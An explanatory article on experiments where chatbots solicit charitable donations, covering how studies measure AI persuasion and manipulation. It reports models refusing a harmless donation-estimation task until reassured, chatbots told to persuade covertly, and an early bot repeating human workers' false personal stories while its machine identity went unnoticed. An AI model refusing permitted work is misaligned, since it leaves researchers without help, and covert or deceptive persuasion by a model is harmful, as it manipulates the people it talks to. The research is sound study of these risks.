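# Charitable donations elicited by chatbots as a measure of AI influence and harm

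## What happens in a chatbot donation experiment, and why is the result ambiguous?

In a chatbot donation experiment, people hold a text conversation with an AI system and then decide how much of a small payment to give to charity. In most of these studies, the chatbot is instructed to get people to donate. Academic researchers and AI companies use the design to test whether AI can move people to act, which is harder to establish than whether it can change their stated opinions. They interpret the donations differently, with some counting them as a benefit of AI and others using them as a proxy for harm.

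### The procedure

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative experiment. The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website where adults take part in research for pay, and paid them about £12 an hour. Each participant also received a £1 bonus to keep or give away. Before the conversation, participants rated how much they supported the charity Save the Children and how willing they were to donate to it, both on scales from 0 to 100.

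Software then assigned each person at random to a conversation partner. Most talked to a persuader, whose task was to get them to donate. For some this was the language model Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve; for others it was a professional fundraiser. A smaller control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, for comparison. Nobody told the persuadees (the people deciding whether to give) whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The two sides took strict turns, and a persuadee could leave after the second exchange or continue up to the tenth. The median conversation had five exchanges and took ten minutes. Then the persuadee chose how much of the £1, if any, to donate.

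Participants normally choose in private how much to donate. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), which collected donation dialogues between pairs of human strangers, already had people enter the amount privately in a text box. Researchers usually end the session with a debriefing, in which they explain what they were studying.

Almost every part of this procedure varies between studies. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) randomly set the bonus between £0.50 and £4 and told their models to persuade people without revealing that they were doing so. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind offered $3 in the United States, £3 in the United Kingdom and ₹180 in India, and let people donate the money in steps of 10 per cent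 to a fictitious campaigning organisation. They then debriefed participants with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, promised participants that their study contained no deception. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The chatbot gave advice but was not instructed to push for a donation. Before talking to it, the chatbot group stated a provisional split, while a control group decided without advice.

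### What the numbers measure

Some people would donate without being persuaded, so the total a chatbot raises is, by itself, little evidence of its influence. The relevant figure is the treatment effect, which is the average outcome in the persuasion group minus the average in the control group. Because participants were assigned at random, the groups should be similar except for the conversation, and a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the conversation caused it.

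The meaning of the measured effect depends on the control group. Comparing the treatment group with people who had a neutral chat isolates the effect of the persuasion, while comparing it with people who had no conversation also includes the effect of chatting with a machine. The control group of Akbulut and colleagues turned over information cards that also argued for one side, so their figure is the extra effect of talking to the chatbot over reading a one-sided case. A chatbot could be quite persuasive and still show no effect on that measure if the cards were just as persuasive.

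Because bonuses differ in size, gifts are easier to compare as a donation share, the percentage of the bonus that a person gives away. Differences between donation shares are measured in percentage points (pp), so 1 pp is one penny of a £1 bonus and four pence of a £4 bonus. In the lottery study, Maier and colleagues found that people without advice allotted an average of £30.40 of the £97 to charity, a donation share of 31.3 per cent, while people who had talked to the chatbot allotted £25.80, or 26.6 per cent. The difference is −4.7 pp. A gap at least that wide would occur about one time in nine even if the advice had no effect, so the study gives no good reason to think that the chatbot made people more or less generous.

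The average donation share can also rise in two ways. More people may give, which economists call the extensive margin, or those who give may donate a larger share, which they call the intensive margin. The average equals the proportion of people who give multiplied by the average share among givers.

In an invented example, ten people each have a £1 bonus. After a neutral chat, four give 50p each and six give nothing. The table compares this with three possible outcomes if the same ten had talked to a persuader instead.

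| Conversation | Who gives | Total raised | Average donation share | Average share among donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 4 people give 50p | £2.00 | 20% | 50% |
| Persuasion, more donors | 6 people give 50p | £3.00 | 30% | 50% |
| Persuasion, larger gifts | 4 people give 75p | £3.00 | 30% | 75% |
| Persuasion, many small new gifts | 4 people give 50p and 4 give 25p | £3.00 | 30% | 37.5% |

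The treatment effect is +10 percentage points in every persuasion row, whether it comes from more donors or larger gifts. Where there are more donors, the chatbot persuaded two people to give who would otherwise have kept everything. Where the gifts are larger, it only got more from people who were already willing to give. This difference may not matter to a charity, but it should matter a good deal to someone who wants to know how the chatbot affected the people it persuaded.

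In the row with many small new gifts, the average among donors falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent because four new donors gave small amounts, although no one gave less than before. Random assignment guarantees a fair comparison between whole groups, and so for the overall average and the number of donors. It doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between only the donors in each group, because persuasion affects who donates. In their fundraising study, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that, compared with human fundraisers, the AI raised the proportion of donors by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 points. The 6.0 figure is easier to interpret because it compares whole groups.

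### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Research on AI mostly uses "persuasion" broadly, for any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, including influence that everyday speech would call "manipulation". *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) adds that the attempt must be intentional and aim in a specified direction. By that stricter definition, the adviser in the lottery study was hardly a persuader, having no amount to aim for.

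El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish two forms of persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence and leaves the person free to weigh them, as when a chatbot truthfully reports what a charity does with a pound and answers questions about it. Manipulation, which includes deception, bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, as when a chatbot invents this information or tells a reluctant person that only someone heartless would refuse. Philosophers dispute exactly where the boundary lies, but these examples fall clearly on either side.

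Influence can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong or damage done by the way a person is influenced, whatever they do afterward. Outcome harm is a resulting belief or action that is bad for that person. El-Sayed and colleagues treat manipulation as always involving some process harm and rational persuasion as involving none, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, honest reasons may persuade someone to adopt a healthier diet, which may unintentionally lead to an eating disorder. They add that outcome harm depends heavily on circumstances, because the same advice to count calories can help one person and endanger another who is already underweight.

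These definitions are harder to apply to real conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. A fundraising message can easily combine a true statistic in its first line with an attempt to make the reader feel guilty in its second. If the reader then donates, the donation alone doesn't show which line prompted it.

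### Why the same gift supports opposite readings

Donations appeal to researchers because they are real, easy to count and cost the giver money, which is why Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, contrast them with the "cheap talk" of stated attitudes. There is also evidence that attitudes are a poor substitute for behavior. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of a chatbot that argued for political petitions, they found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version raised support for a petition and how many people it got to sign. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, also chose charity because a decision to give draws on personal values, calculation, empathy and trust all at once.

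That mixture of motives makes giving interesting to study but the result hard to interpret. Suppose three people each give 50p after talking to the same chatbot. The first has been short of money all week, gives on impulse and regrets it within the hour. The second has supported the charity for years and is glad of the reminder. The third has no view about the charity but finds it awkward to keep saying no, and gives 50p to end the conversation. The researchers record the same donation for all three. Save the Children receives £1.50, which may leave some child better off, but that real gain goes to someone outside the conversation.

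A single donation can also have more than one motive. In a sample dialogue from Wang and colleagues' paper, the persuader says that if the other person gives the full 30 cents, "i will have no moral right to donate less". The persuadee, who helps to run a small aid organisation in the Philippines, agrees to give it all. The remark puts pressure on the persuadee, who plainly also cares about the cause, and nobody could tell from the 30 cents how much each influenced the decision.

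Published studies have labelled the same kind of act differently. Caffier and colleagues had people divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and real cancer charities after reading short written appeals, then told them that the team would carry out their donations. They called the language model's effect "prosocial persuasion". Genç and colleagues had 360 people each talk with one of eight chatbots that differed in style. People who talked with a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and trusted it less but tended to give more, and the team read this as a warning about manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues went furthest, using changes in belief and behaviour, including donations, as a proxy for outcome harm.

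The researchers had a decent reason for using donations to measure harm. It would be unethical to seriously harm participants to test whether a chatbot can, so the experiment substitutes a mild cost, a forgone bonus. But the researchers define an outcome as harmful only if it goes against the person's self-interest, and the size of a donation doesn't show whether it did. In their policy experiment, the fictitious organisation always campaigned for the view the participant had just expressed, so some donors may have been spending their money exactly as they wished.

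Separating three questions clears up much of the confusion: how strong the influence was, whether it harmed the person, and whether it was manipulative. The treatment effect is the right kind of evidence for the strength of the influence, at least for gifts of the size and in the setting that the researchers tested. To judge harm, one has to compare how things go for the persuadee with the gift to how they would have gone without it. This also requires a view of what is good for a person, since any donation is a loss on a narrow view but may be money well spent on a wider one. Whether the influence was manipulative depends on what the persuader said and how it affected the persuadee's reasoning, so one has to read the conversation to find out.

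Influence, manipulation and harm can occur in almost any combination. A chatbot that gives accurate facts may persuade a comfortable donor to give the entire bonus and thank it afterwards, which is strong influence without manipulation or harm. The same facts may lead someone else to give away a pound they needed for the bus home, which is harm without manipulation. A chatbot that invents a story about a dying child but persuades no one has a treatment effect of zero, although Akbulut and colleagues hold that attempts at manipulation can harm people whether or not they succeed.

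## What did the first donation dialogues and chatbots show?

Chatbot donation experiments grew out of PersuasionForGood, a set of 1,017 typed dialogues between people that Wang and colleagues released in 2019. In each, one stranger tried to persuade another to give money to Save the Children. The team collected the dialogues as a step towards building a persuasive chatbot, and a year later several of its members tested such a chatbot on people who could give away their own pay. Researchers have kept using the dialogues, mostly in studies where no real money is at stake.

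### The human conversations

Over two months, the team recruited 1,285 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some took part more than once, making 1,017 pairs in total. Everyone began with a survey of their personality, moral outlook, values and way of making decisions. The researchers then randomly chose one member of each pair to be the persuader. Persuaders got tips on persuasion with example sentences, while persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Each person had to take at least ten turns, and the researchers encouraged pairs to continue until they reached an agreement. Afterwards, both people privately entered how much of their pay they wanted to give.

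Fifty-four per cent of the persuadees (545 people) gave something. So did 42 per cent of the persuaders (424 people), although nobody was trying to persuade them. The average donation was $0.35.

That average is hard to convert into a donation share because the size of the payment is unclear. Participants could give at most what they earned from the task. In Wang and colleagues' sample dialogue, the pair treat $0.30 as the full reward, which can't have been the limit for everyone if the average gift was $0.35. In another dialogue from the set, reproduced in *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome* (2024), the persuader says the other person can give up to two dollars.

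A more serious limitation is the lack of a control condition. Every persuadee talked to a persuader, so there is no way to tell how many of the 545 would have given if a text box had offered them the chance. The persuaders are a poor substitute for a control group, since they had just argued for the charity for ten turns or more and may have persuaded themselves to give. The 54 per cent is the rate of giving after a personal appeal, and the effect of the appeal on that rate is unknown.

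In the surveys, agreeable people and those who put more weight on caring for others were more likely to donate. Older people and those who described themselves as rational decision-makers were also more likely to donate, but to a lesser degree. This is consistent with many donors acting on values they already held. It doesn't rule out that the conversation influenced them, because caring people may also be easier to persuade with a good appeal.

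### Ten strategies

Four research assistants labelled each sentence in 300 of the dialogues to find out how the persuaders made their case. They used ten categories of persuasion, plus others for greetings, thanks and the donation request. Seven of the ten are appeals, which give the persuadee a reason or motive to donate. The other three are inquiries, which draw the persuadee into the conversation and help the persuader adapt the appeal.

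| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example from the dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Argues from reasons and evidence that a gift will help | "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today." |
| Emotion appeal | Tries to arouse empathy, anger or guilt, or tells a moving story | "This should make you mad and want to help." |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or points to its website | "And the charity is highly rated with many positive rewards." |
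| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a little first, then for more | "sometimes even a small help is a lot" |
| Self-modeling | Announces a gift of their own as an example to follow | "I will match your donation." |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or of receiving help | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." |
| Donation information | Explains how to give and where the money goes | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." |
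| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the persuadee's opinions or expectations | "What do you think of the charity?" |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own life | "Do you have kids?" |

The categories are less precise than they look in the table. The example of a logical appeal contains no argument and is closer to praise. The labels also don't cleanly separate rational persuasion from manipulation, since a single category covers both sad facts and attempts to induce guilt.

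Wang and colleagues then tested which strategies were linked to giving, using 252 persuadees from the labelled dialogues. Only donation information had a statistically significant association. They suggest that clear instructions may make it easier to act, or that people who already intended to donate may have asked how, in which case the decision to give led to the instructions.

Another reason for caution is that the team tested ten strategies. They counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. If none of the strategies mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result.

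Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, repeated the exercise on all 1,017 dialogues. They used three language models to sort the persuaders' 10,600 turns into 41 strategies, grouped in 11 categories, and corrected for the number of tests. No category was significantly associated with giving. Among the individual strategies, guilt was associated with less giving, as people gave in 32.7 per cent of the dialogues where the main model found an attempt to induce it, against 56.0 per cent of the rest. Reciprocity, such as an offer to match the gift, was associated with more giving (72.2 per cent against 52.2).

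The gap of about 23 percentage points appeared with all three models, although their guilt labels often differed and only 16 dialogues got the label from all three. The gap doesn't show that guilt backfires, because persuaders chose their words in response to the other person, and someone who is getting nowhere may well turn to guilt as a last resort. The same problem affects reciprocity. In the example that Petrova and colleagues give, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself," the other person had evidently agreed already. The researchers acknowledge that the causation could run in this direction. Controlling for the persuadee's mood and interest during the conversation doesn't settle which way it runs, because the persuader's words affect those too.

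A persuader's choice of strategy therefore partly reflects how well the conversation is going. Testing whether a strategy works requires assigning it at random, which is much easier with a chatbot than with a human volunteer.

### Promises and payments

Because people typed their donations in private, the researchers could compare what persuadees promised with what they paid. In the 300 labelled dialogues, 236 persuadees agreed to donate. Of these, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had promised, and 7 gave more.

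Wang and colleagues report these groups as 43, 11 and 3 per cent. The first two figures don't fit the stated base, since 88 out of 236 is 37 per cent and 22 is 9 per cent. They would fit a base of about 204, so either the base or the percentages must be wrong. Either way, between 37 and 43 per cent of the people who said yes paid nothing.

A transcript alone can make persuasion look more successful than it was. About four in five persuadees in the labelled dialogues agreed to give, but only about half of all persuadees in the dataset gave anything. People can agree without giving any money, and agreeing is a convenient way to end a conversation with someone who keeps asking. Some of the 88 may have said yes for that reason and then kept their money once the persuader could no longer see them. Others may have changed their minds or forgotten. The team found that agreeable people seemed more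 likely to keep their word, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

Anyone who agreed to donate only because of social pressure could easily back out in the private text box, and many people did. The payments are therefore better evidence of willingness to give than the promises are. They aren't perfect evidence, because a person can feel bound by a promise, or guilty about breaking it, even when nobody is watching.

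### Who was supposed to benefit?

The justification in the 2019 paper's short ethics section shifts partway through. Wang and colleagues begin with the Roman rhetorician Quintilian, who defined a persuader as "a good man speaking well". They conclude that a good intention, one that "benefits the persuadees", must come before any work on making a chatbot persuasive. But they then defend their choice of task by saying that it "involves persuasion to benefit children". The persuadees are low-paid online workers, not children, and they immediately earn less if the persuasion succeeds.

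The two standards are compatible if giving benefits the giver. The ethics section doesn't argue this, but some participants told the team that the task was among the most meaningful they had done on the site. The section also suggests using persuasive chatbots to help people fulfil their own goals, such as exercising more, which meets the original standard much more directly. It asks developers to tell people that they are talking to a machine, give them a way to reach the human team, and get active consent before using their personal data.

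### The first chatbot test

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human persuader with a chatbot. They recruited 790 people on Mechanical Turk and paid them $2 for about 15 minutes of surveys and conversation. Participants could give any part of the $2 to Save the Children. As in the earlier study, they typed the final amount in private, regardless of what they had said in the chat.

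The chatbot was much simpler than a modern language model. One component sorted each user message into one of 14 types, such as a question about the charity or an agreement to donate, and got about 84 per cent right after the team added hand-written rules. A second component chose the next step from a fixed agenda. A third supplied the words, using templates for the inquiries and sentences from the human dialogues for the appeals.

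The chatbot first greeted the user, asked its opening questions, if it had any, and proposed a donation. If the user didn't agree, it went through its appeals in a fixed order: credibility, emotion, logic, self-modeling, foot-in-the-door and personal story. If the user asked about the charity, it answered and returned to its place in the list. Once the user agreed, it asked for an amount and then said, "Any chance you would consider making a greater donation?" It then confirmed the amount and said goodbye. In the sample conversation, the user offers $1 and raises it to $2 after this question.

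The researchers randomly varied two things in a two-by-four design, with about 100 people in each of the eight combinations. The name beside the chatbot's messages was either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". The chatbot opened with two personal questions (such as whether the user had children), two less personal ones, all four, or none. The human dialogues lacked this kind of random assignment.

Across all conditions, 45 per cent of people donated. Shi and colleagues note that this is somewhat below the 54 per cent in the human conversations, but the comparison is loose because people weren't randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot, and the two studies took place at different times. The team also removed people it judged careless or uncooperative, such as those who typed fewer than 50 words in total. This could exclude people who kept refusing in three or four words, which would raise the donation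 rate. Again, every participant faced a persuader, so the 45 per cent includes people who would have given anyway.

The opening questions made no significant difference overall. If anything, people gave slightly more often when the chatbot went straight to the request.

The results on identity are more complicated, because the "bot" label had no visible effect on what people believed, even though it appeared at least ten times. Among those who saw "Jessie (bot)" throughout the conversation, 36.1 per cent said afterwards that they had been talking to a human, compared with 34.3 per cent of those who saw only "Jessie". The researchers found this worrying because California had just begun to require commercial chatbots to disclose what they are.

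People who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate, with odds about 1.55 times as high as those of people who did not. That ratio would result, for example, if 52 per cent of believers and 41 per cent of sceptics donated. The link was stronger when the chatbot had asked personal questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that perceived identity affects giving and that designers who want more donations should make chatbots respond more naturally.

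This conclusion goes further than the design allows. The researchers could randomly assign only the label, not what participants believed about Jessie. People who took Jessie for a human may have been more trusting to begin with, or the software may have happened to make fewer mistakes in their conversations. The decision about giving could also have shaped the belief, because users who agreed got a thank-you and a quick goodbye, while those who refused got one appeal after another. One participant may well have refused before deciding that Jessie was a chatbot, since the reason given was that "they wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly".

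The same difficulty affects the team's finding about disclosure. Among participants who believed the label, the odds of a donation were about 40 per cent lower with "Jessie (bot)" than with "Jessie". But this analysis keeps roughly a third of the "Jessie" group and nearly two thirds of the "Jessie (bot)" group, so it compares an unusually credulous minority with a much more typical majority. Random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable, for the same reason that it doesn't when only donors are compared. The experiment is good evidence that a small label often fails to inform people, but weak evidence of how they would give if it did inform them.

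Some participants in this study also entered a different amount from the one they had promised. Among those who believed the label, this was more common when they thought they were talking to a human. The paper suggests that people feel more pressure to look generous in front of another person than in front of a machine. If so, a chatbot might elicit fewer insincere promises than a human, which would be an advantage. The belief problem applies here as well, so this is only a possibility.

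Shi and colleagues broadened the earlier paper's ethical standard. They again invoked Quintilian, but defined a good chatbot as one that benefits users "and the society at large", gives users accurate information and leaves them free to make up their own minds. Their chatbot, Jessie, did not fit this standard well. Half of the participants saw no sign that Jessie was a machine. It also borrowed its appeals from Mechanical Turk workers, so it could repeat a worker's honest promise to donate or story about a brother, which was false coming from a program.

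### From donors to test material

From 2020, researchers also used the dialogues to train and test software, because each one has a clear goal and a recorded result. *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding* (2020) used the 300 labelled dialogues to train programs that recognise persuasion strategies. *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent* (2022) used the full set to develop an agent that tracks how far a conversation has progressed towards a donation. Neither these two papers nor the later uses described below put a new donor's money at stake. They either reuse decisions that people made in the original study or have software stand in for the donor. In studies where people role-play a donation, a person does decide, but no money is at stake.

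Song and Wang (2024), in *Would You Like to Make a Donation?*, moved from recognising persuasion to producing it. In their system, one model chooses a persuasion strategy and GPT-2, an early language model they trained further on the dialogues, writes a reply that uses it. To measure how persuasive the replies were, they built another model that predicts the donation from the persuader's side of a conversation. It predicted 22.8 cents for their system and 23.6 cents for the human persuaders, which they took as a sign that the system came close to human performance.

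The predictor was too weak to support that. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.31 with the real donations, so they accounted for about a tenth of the variation. They also didn't take into account how anybody responded to the system. In a sample conversation, the system asks, "If you can't donate now, why not now?" Song and Wang rightly list this among its faults, but such a line might have affected a real persuadee's donation much more than it affected the predicted one.

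Other researchers have used the recorded donations to study how persuasion unfolds. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes text. They used conversations written by GPT-4o for training and then tested the probes on the human dialogues. The signs of success or failure were clearest around the middle of the human dialogues, before the pleasantries at the end, but in the last turn or two of conversations between language models. Simulated persuadees may therefore give in at a different point than people do, and perhaps for different reasons. The researchers also counted a human conversation as persuasive whenever the person donated, which credited the persuader with gifts that might have happened anyway.

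### Refusals and a $700 donation

In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave language models the persuader's lines and asked them to estimate how much the other person had donated. The models often refused, replying that it was against their ethical guidelines to process dialogues in which one person tries to convince another to donate money. The refusals became less frequent after the researchers added a note that the dataset had been created with the good intention of giving to charity.

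I would be easy to make too much of this.

The task was only to guess a number about a conversation that had ended years earlier, and the persuaders' words were the same with or without the note. A refusal that depends on the stated purpose is poor evidence that the conversations harmed anyone. It does resemble the 2019 ethics section, where the justification was also based mostly on the good cause.

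In the same study, Labruna and colleagues first told the models that donations ranged from $0 to $700, "as found in the dataset", but dropped the range from the prompt because it led to overestimates. The range is strange because participants could give no more than their pay for a short online task.

A real gift of $700 also doesn't fit the published average. At $0.35 each, 1,017 persuadees would have given about $356 in total. Even if the average covers the persuaders as well, the total comes to about $712, which would leave $12 for everyone else. Petrova and colleagues used the public version of the data and report a mean of $2.17, about six times the original figure. So the public file seems to contain large entries that were left out of the 2019 average or treated differently.

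Song and Wang had the same problem and excluded donations above $5, about 3 per cent of the data. The payment cap rules out their suggestion that a $100 entry might come from someone very wealthy and generous. More likely, some people typed "50" in the text box when they meant 50 cents, and others typed any number as a joke. This is a guess, as the published accounts don't explain the entries. Until they are explained, the proportion of people who gave is a safer figure than any average in dollars taken from the raw file. For example, Petrova and colleagues found a mean gift of $0.67 in dialogues with guilt and $2.34 in the rest, but a few impossible entries could account for much of that gap.

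### Simulated donors in 2026

By November 2026, the donation task had become one of several standard tests of whether a language model can pursue a goal through conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models persuade better when the conversation is set up like a series of calls to a software tool, so that they keep their earlier reasoning from one turn to the next. Two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, asked for part of a $2 payment, and a third, GPT-6-Luna, played the donor in 200 personas.

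With this set-up, the average simulated gift rose from $0.68 to $0.76 for Qwen and from $0.67 to $0.69 for DeepSeek, relative to ordinary conversations where the models also reasoned before replying. Part of the difference seems to come from the opening request. Each conversation ended as soon as the simulated donor settled on an amount, so a persuader that started by mentioning a small sum could get only that. The 2020 chatbot avoided this by asking for more after the user agreed.

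Chen and colleagues state that no real money changed hands, and that reaching a goal more often doesn't show that the conversation was good for everyone in it. Their results are evidence of how the two models behave under different set-ups, but much weaker evidence of how people behave. The simulated donors gave something in 85 to 97 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and set-up, while 54 per cent of people gave to a human stranger in 2019 and 45 per cent to Jessie in 2020. Current models may be far better persuaders than the human strangers or Jessie, or GPT-6-Luna may agree to donate more readily than a person with $2 to lose, and the simulation can't separate these explanations.

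## Do language-model chatbots raise giving above what people would give anyway?

Language-model chatbots do raise giving, though only modestly in the best test so far. In September 2025, people in the United Kingdom who talked to a persuasive chatbot gave away 4.9 percentage points more of their study bonus than people who had a neutral chat. The 2019 dialogues and the 2020 test of Jessie don't allow this comparison because everyone in them talked to a persuader. Later experiments added a control condition, but they differ in whose money was at stake, and some results that look like extra giving only show where a fixed sum went.

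### Money Talks

*Gemma 2*, Google's June 2024 technical report on its open language model of the same name, includes an early controlled test called Money Talks. It was one of several checks for dangerous persuasive abilities. Google was concerned that a persuasive model could make other risks worse, for example by helping an attacker talk people into breaching their own security.

Participants learned at the start that they would receive a £20 bonus and could donate part of it to charity. They talked to a model that tried to get them to donate as much as possible, then said how much they wanted to give. A comparison group answered the same question immediately, without talking to a chatbot.

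| Condition | Mean gift | Share of the £20 | Difference from no chatbot (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | £2.61 ± £0.70 | 13.1% | |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | £4.10 ± £0.90 | 20.5% | +£1.49 (£0.35 to £2.63) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | £3.15 ± £0.99 | 15.8% | +£0.54 (−£0.67 to £1.75) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | £3.45 ± £1.04 | 17.3% | +£0.84 (−£0.41 to £2.09) |
| Gemma 2 27B | £3.72 ± £1.07 | 18.6% | +£1.11 (−£0.17 to £2.39) |

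Google published the mean gifts and their margins. The last column is a rough calculation from those margins and assumes that each condition had different participants.

People who had no chatbot gave £2.61 on average, less than any of the four chatbot groups. Google reported no significant difference between any of the models and this baseline, but that is not evidence that the chatbots had no effect. For Gemma 2, the data are reasonably consistent with anything from a small decrease to an increase of £2.39, which would nearly double the average gift.

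The test was too imprecise to reliably detect a moderate effect. If a chatbot raised the average gift by £1, or 5 percentage points of the bonus, a test with margins of error as wide as Gemma 2's would find a significant difference only about one time in three. The chatbot would have to raise the average gift by about £1.80, to about 70 per cent above the baseline, for the test to detect the effect four times in five.

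The conclusion also looks doubtful for Gemini 1.0 Pro, because the approximate interval for its difference from the baseline lies wholly above zero. Google may have judged significance by whether the intervals around the two averages overlap, which they do by a few pence, but two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. Comparing four models with the baseline makes it more likely that one will stand out by luck, though the result is still close to the usual threshold for significance after allowing for this.

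Averaging the four chatbot groups with equal weight gives £3.61, about £1 more than the baseline, with an interval for the difference of roughly 13p to £1.86. This calculation is post hoc, and it is fair only if the groups were otherwise alike. Still, Money Talks is better described as weak evidence for a small or moderate effect than as a failure to persuade.

The baseline group didn't talk to anyone, so some of the difference may also come from chatting itself. In *Donations in the digital age*, Dadic et al. (2025) registered a trial to examine this. It compares people who enter a donation on a form with people who chat to a human or a chatbot. It also examines whether people feel close to the other party or worry about how they come across.

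Another of Google's tests suggests that people who like a chatbot more may not give more money at its request. In role-played conversations between old friends, 65 per cent of participants felt a personal connection with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the lowest share for any of the four models, but it had the highest average gift in Money Talks. Four models are far too few to establish a pattern, but much larger experiments later found a similar gap between what people think and what they do.

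### An experiment large enough to find a small effect

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in their two experiments on political action. Each experiment covered eight causes, each with a real British petition sponsored by an organisation such as Compassion in World Farming, which wanted to end the suffering of mother pigs, or the Woodland Trust, which wanted governments to protect trees.

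The 8,000 participants in Study 1 first rated their support for the petition and its sponsor on seven-point scales, then had a text conversation with one of five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. About a fifth, the control condition, discussed an unrelated subject such as recycling or antibiotics. The model tried to persuade the others. After the conversation, which averaged about five turns, participants rated their support again and could sign the petition in a pop-up window. The signatures were real, and signers' names and email addresses went to the petition website.

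Participants could also donate any part of a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 to the sponsor. They could raise more for it by clicking repeatedly in a dull task that earned the organisation 3p per click, up to £3. They could move the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent organisation that evaluates charities.

| Outcome | Study | Treatment effect | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
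| Share of the bonus donated | 1 | +4.9 pp (£0.08) | Part of their own pay |
| Clicks to raise money | 1 | +2.3 clicks | Time and tedium |
| Money kept with the sponsor, not moved to GiveWell | 1 | +11.3 pp | None |
| Petition signed | 1 | +12.8 pp | A moment, a name and an email address |
| Petition signed | 2 | +16.2 to +23.7 pp, depending on strategy | The same |

Only the first row measures people giving away money they could have kept. The clicking task also raised money for charity, about 7p more per person, but participants gave effort rather than their own money. The petition figures don't directly measure donations. Readers can easily miss these differences because the paper's headline result is a rise of 19.7 percentage points in petition signing, about four times the donation figure.

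The effect on donations is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Donations vary most when everyone gives either everything or nothing. Even then, with about 1,600 people in the control condition and 6,400 in the others, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) would be about 1.4 percentage points. The observed effect is three and a half times as large.

The estimated effects of 8p and 4.9 percentage points roughly agree. If the four bonuses were equally common, the average bonus was just under £1.88, and 4.9 per cent of that is about 9p. The chatbots might have raised giving by a smaller share of the larger bonuses, but a one-penny difference is too small to show this.

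The 4.9-point rise in the share of bonus money donated can't be compared directly with the 12.8 per cent of people who signed the petition because of the conversation. The rise in donations could come from one person in twenty giving away a whole bonus that they would otherwise have kept. If the extra donors instead gave 40 per cent of their bonus, about 12 in every 100 people would have to become donors to produce the same average, which is close to the petition figure. Donations seem likely to be harder to elicit than signatures, since signing is free, but the gap between the two figures doesn't prove it.

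### What the models were trying to do

The donations were mostly a by-product of conversations that had another goal. The models were instructed to persuade participants to sign the petition without revealing that they were trying to persuade anyone. Some prompts focused on information about the petition, others focused on information about the sponsoring organisation, and the rest came from a pool of 200 prompts.

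A model told to ask for money might well raise more. In the fundraising study, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first released as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a model given that goal did better than professional canvassers.

Hiding the intent to persuade could also have increased the effect. Someone who thinks a chatbot is just discussing animal welfare may be less guarded than someone who knows it is meant to get a signature. The control condition was a neutral chat, so the comparison doesn't show what open persuasion would have achieved. The 4.9 points are an estimate for covert persuasion, and a charity that introduced its chatbot as a fundraiser couldn't count on the same result.

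### Giving more, or giving elsewhere

The GiveWell option separates generosity from attachment to a cause. Participants who had raised money and simply wanted to do good with it could reasonably leave it with the sponsor of the petition they had just discussed or move it to GiveWell at no cost. Persuasion made participants 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the sponsor.

This suggests that the chatbots made people favour the sponsor in particular, rather than just making them more willing to give. That benefits the sponsor at GiveWell's expense. Whether it is a good result overall depends on whether the sponsor would use the money better than the charities GiveWell recommends, which the experiment didn't measure.

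White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, tested whether a language model could persuade people to shift money from their favourite charity to the Against Malaria Foundation. They asked about 1,950 Americans to divide $1 between the two charities, both before and after an intervention. Some participants talked with a model that argued for the malaria charity, some read a fixed message that a model had written for the same purpose, and the rest had a control conversation.

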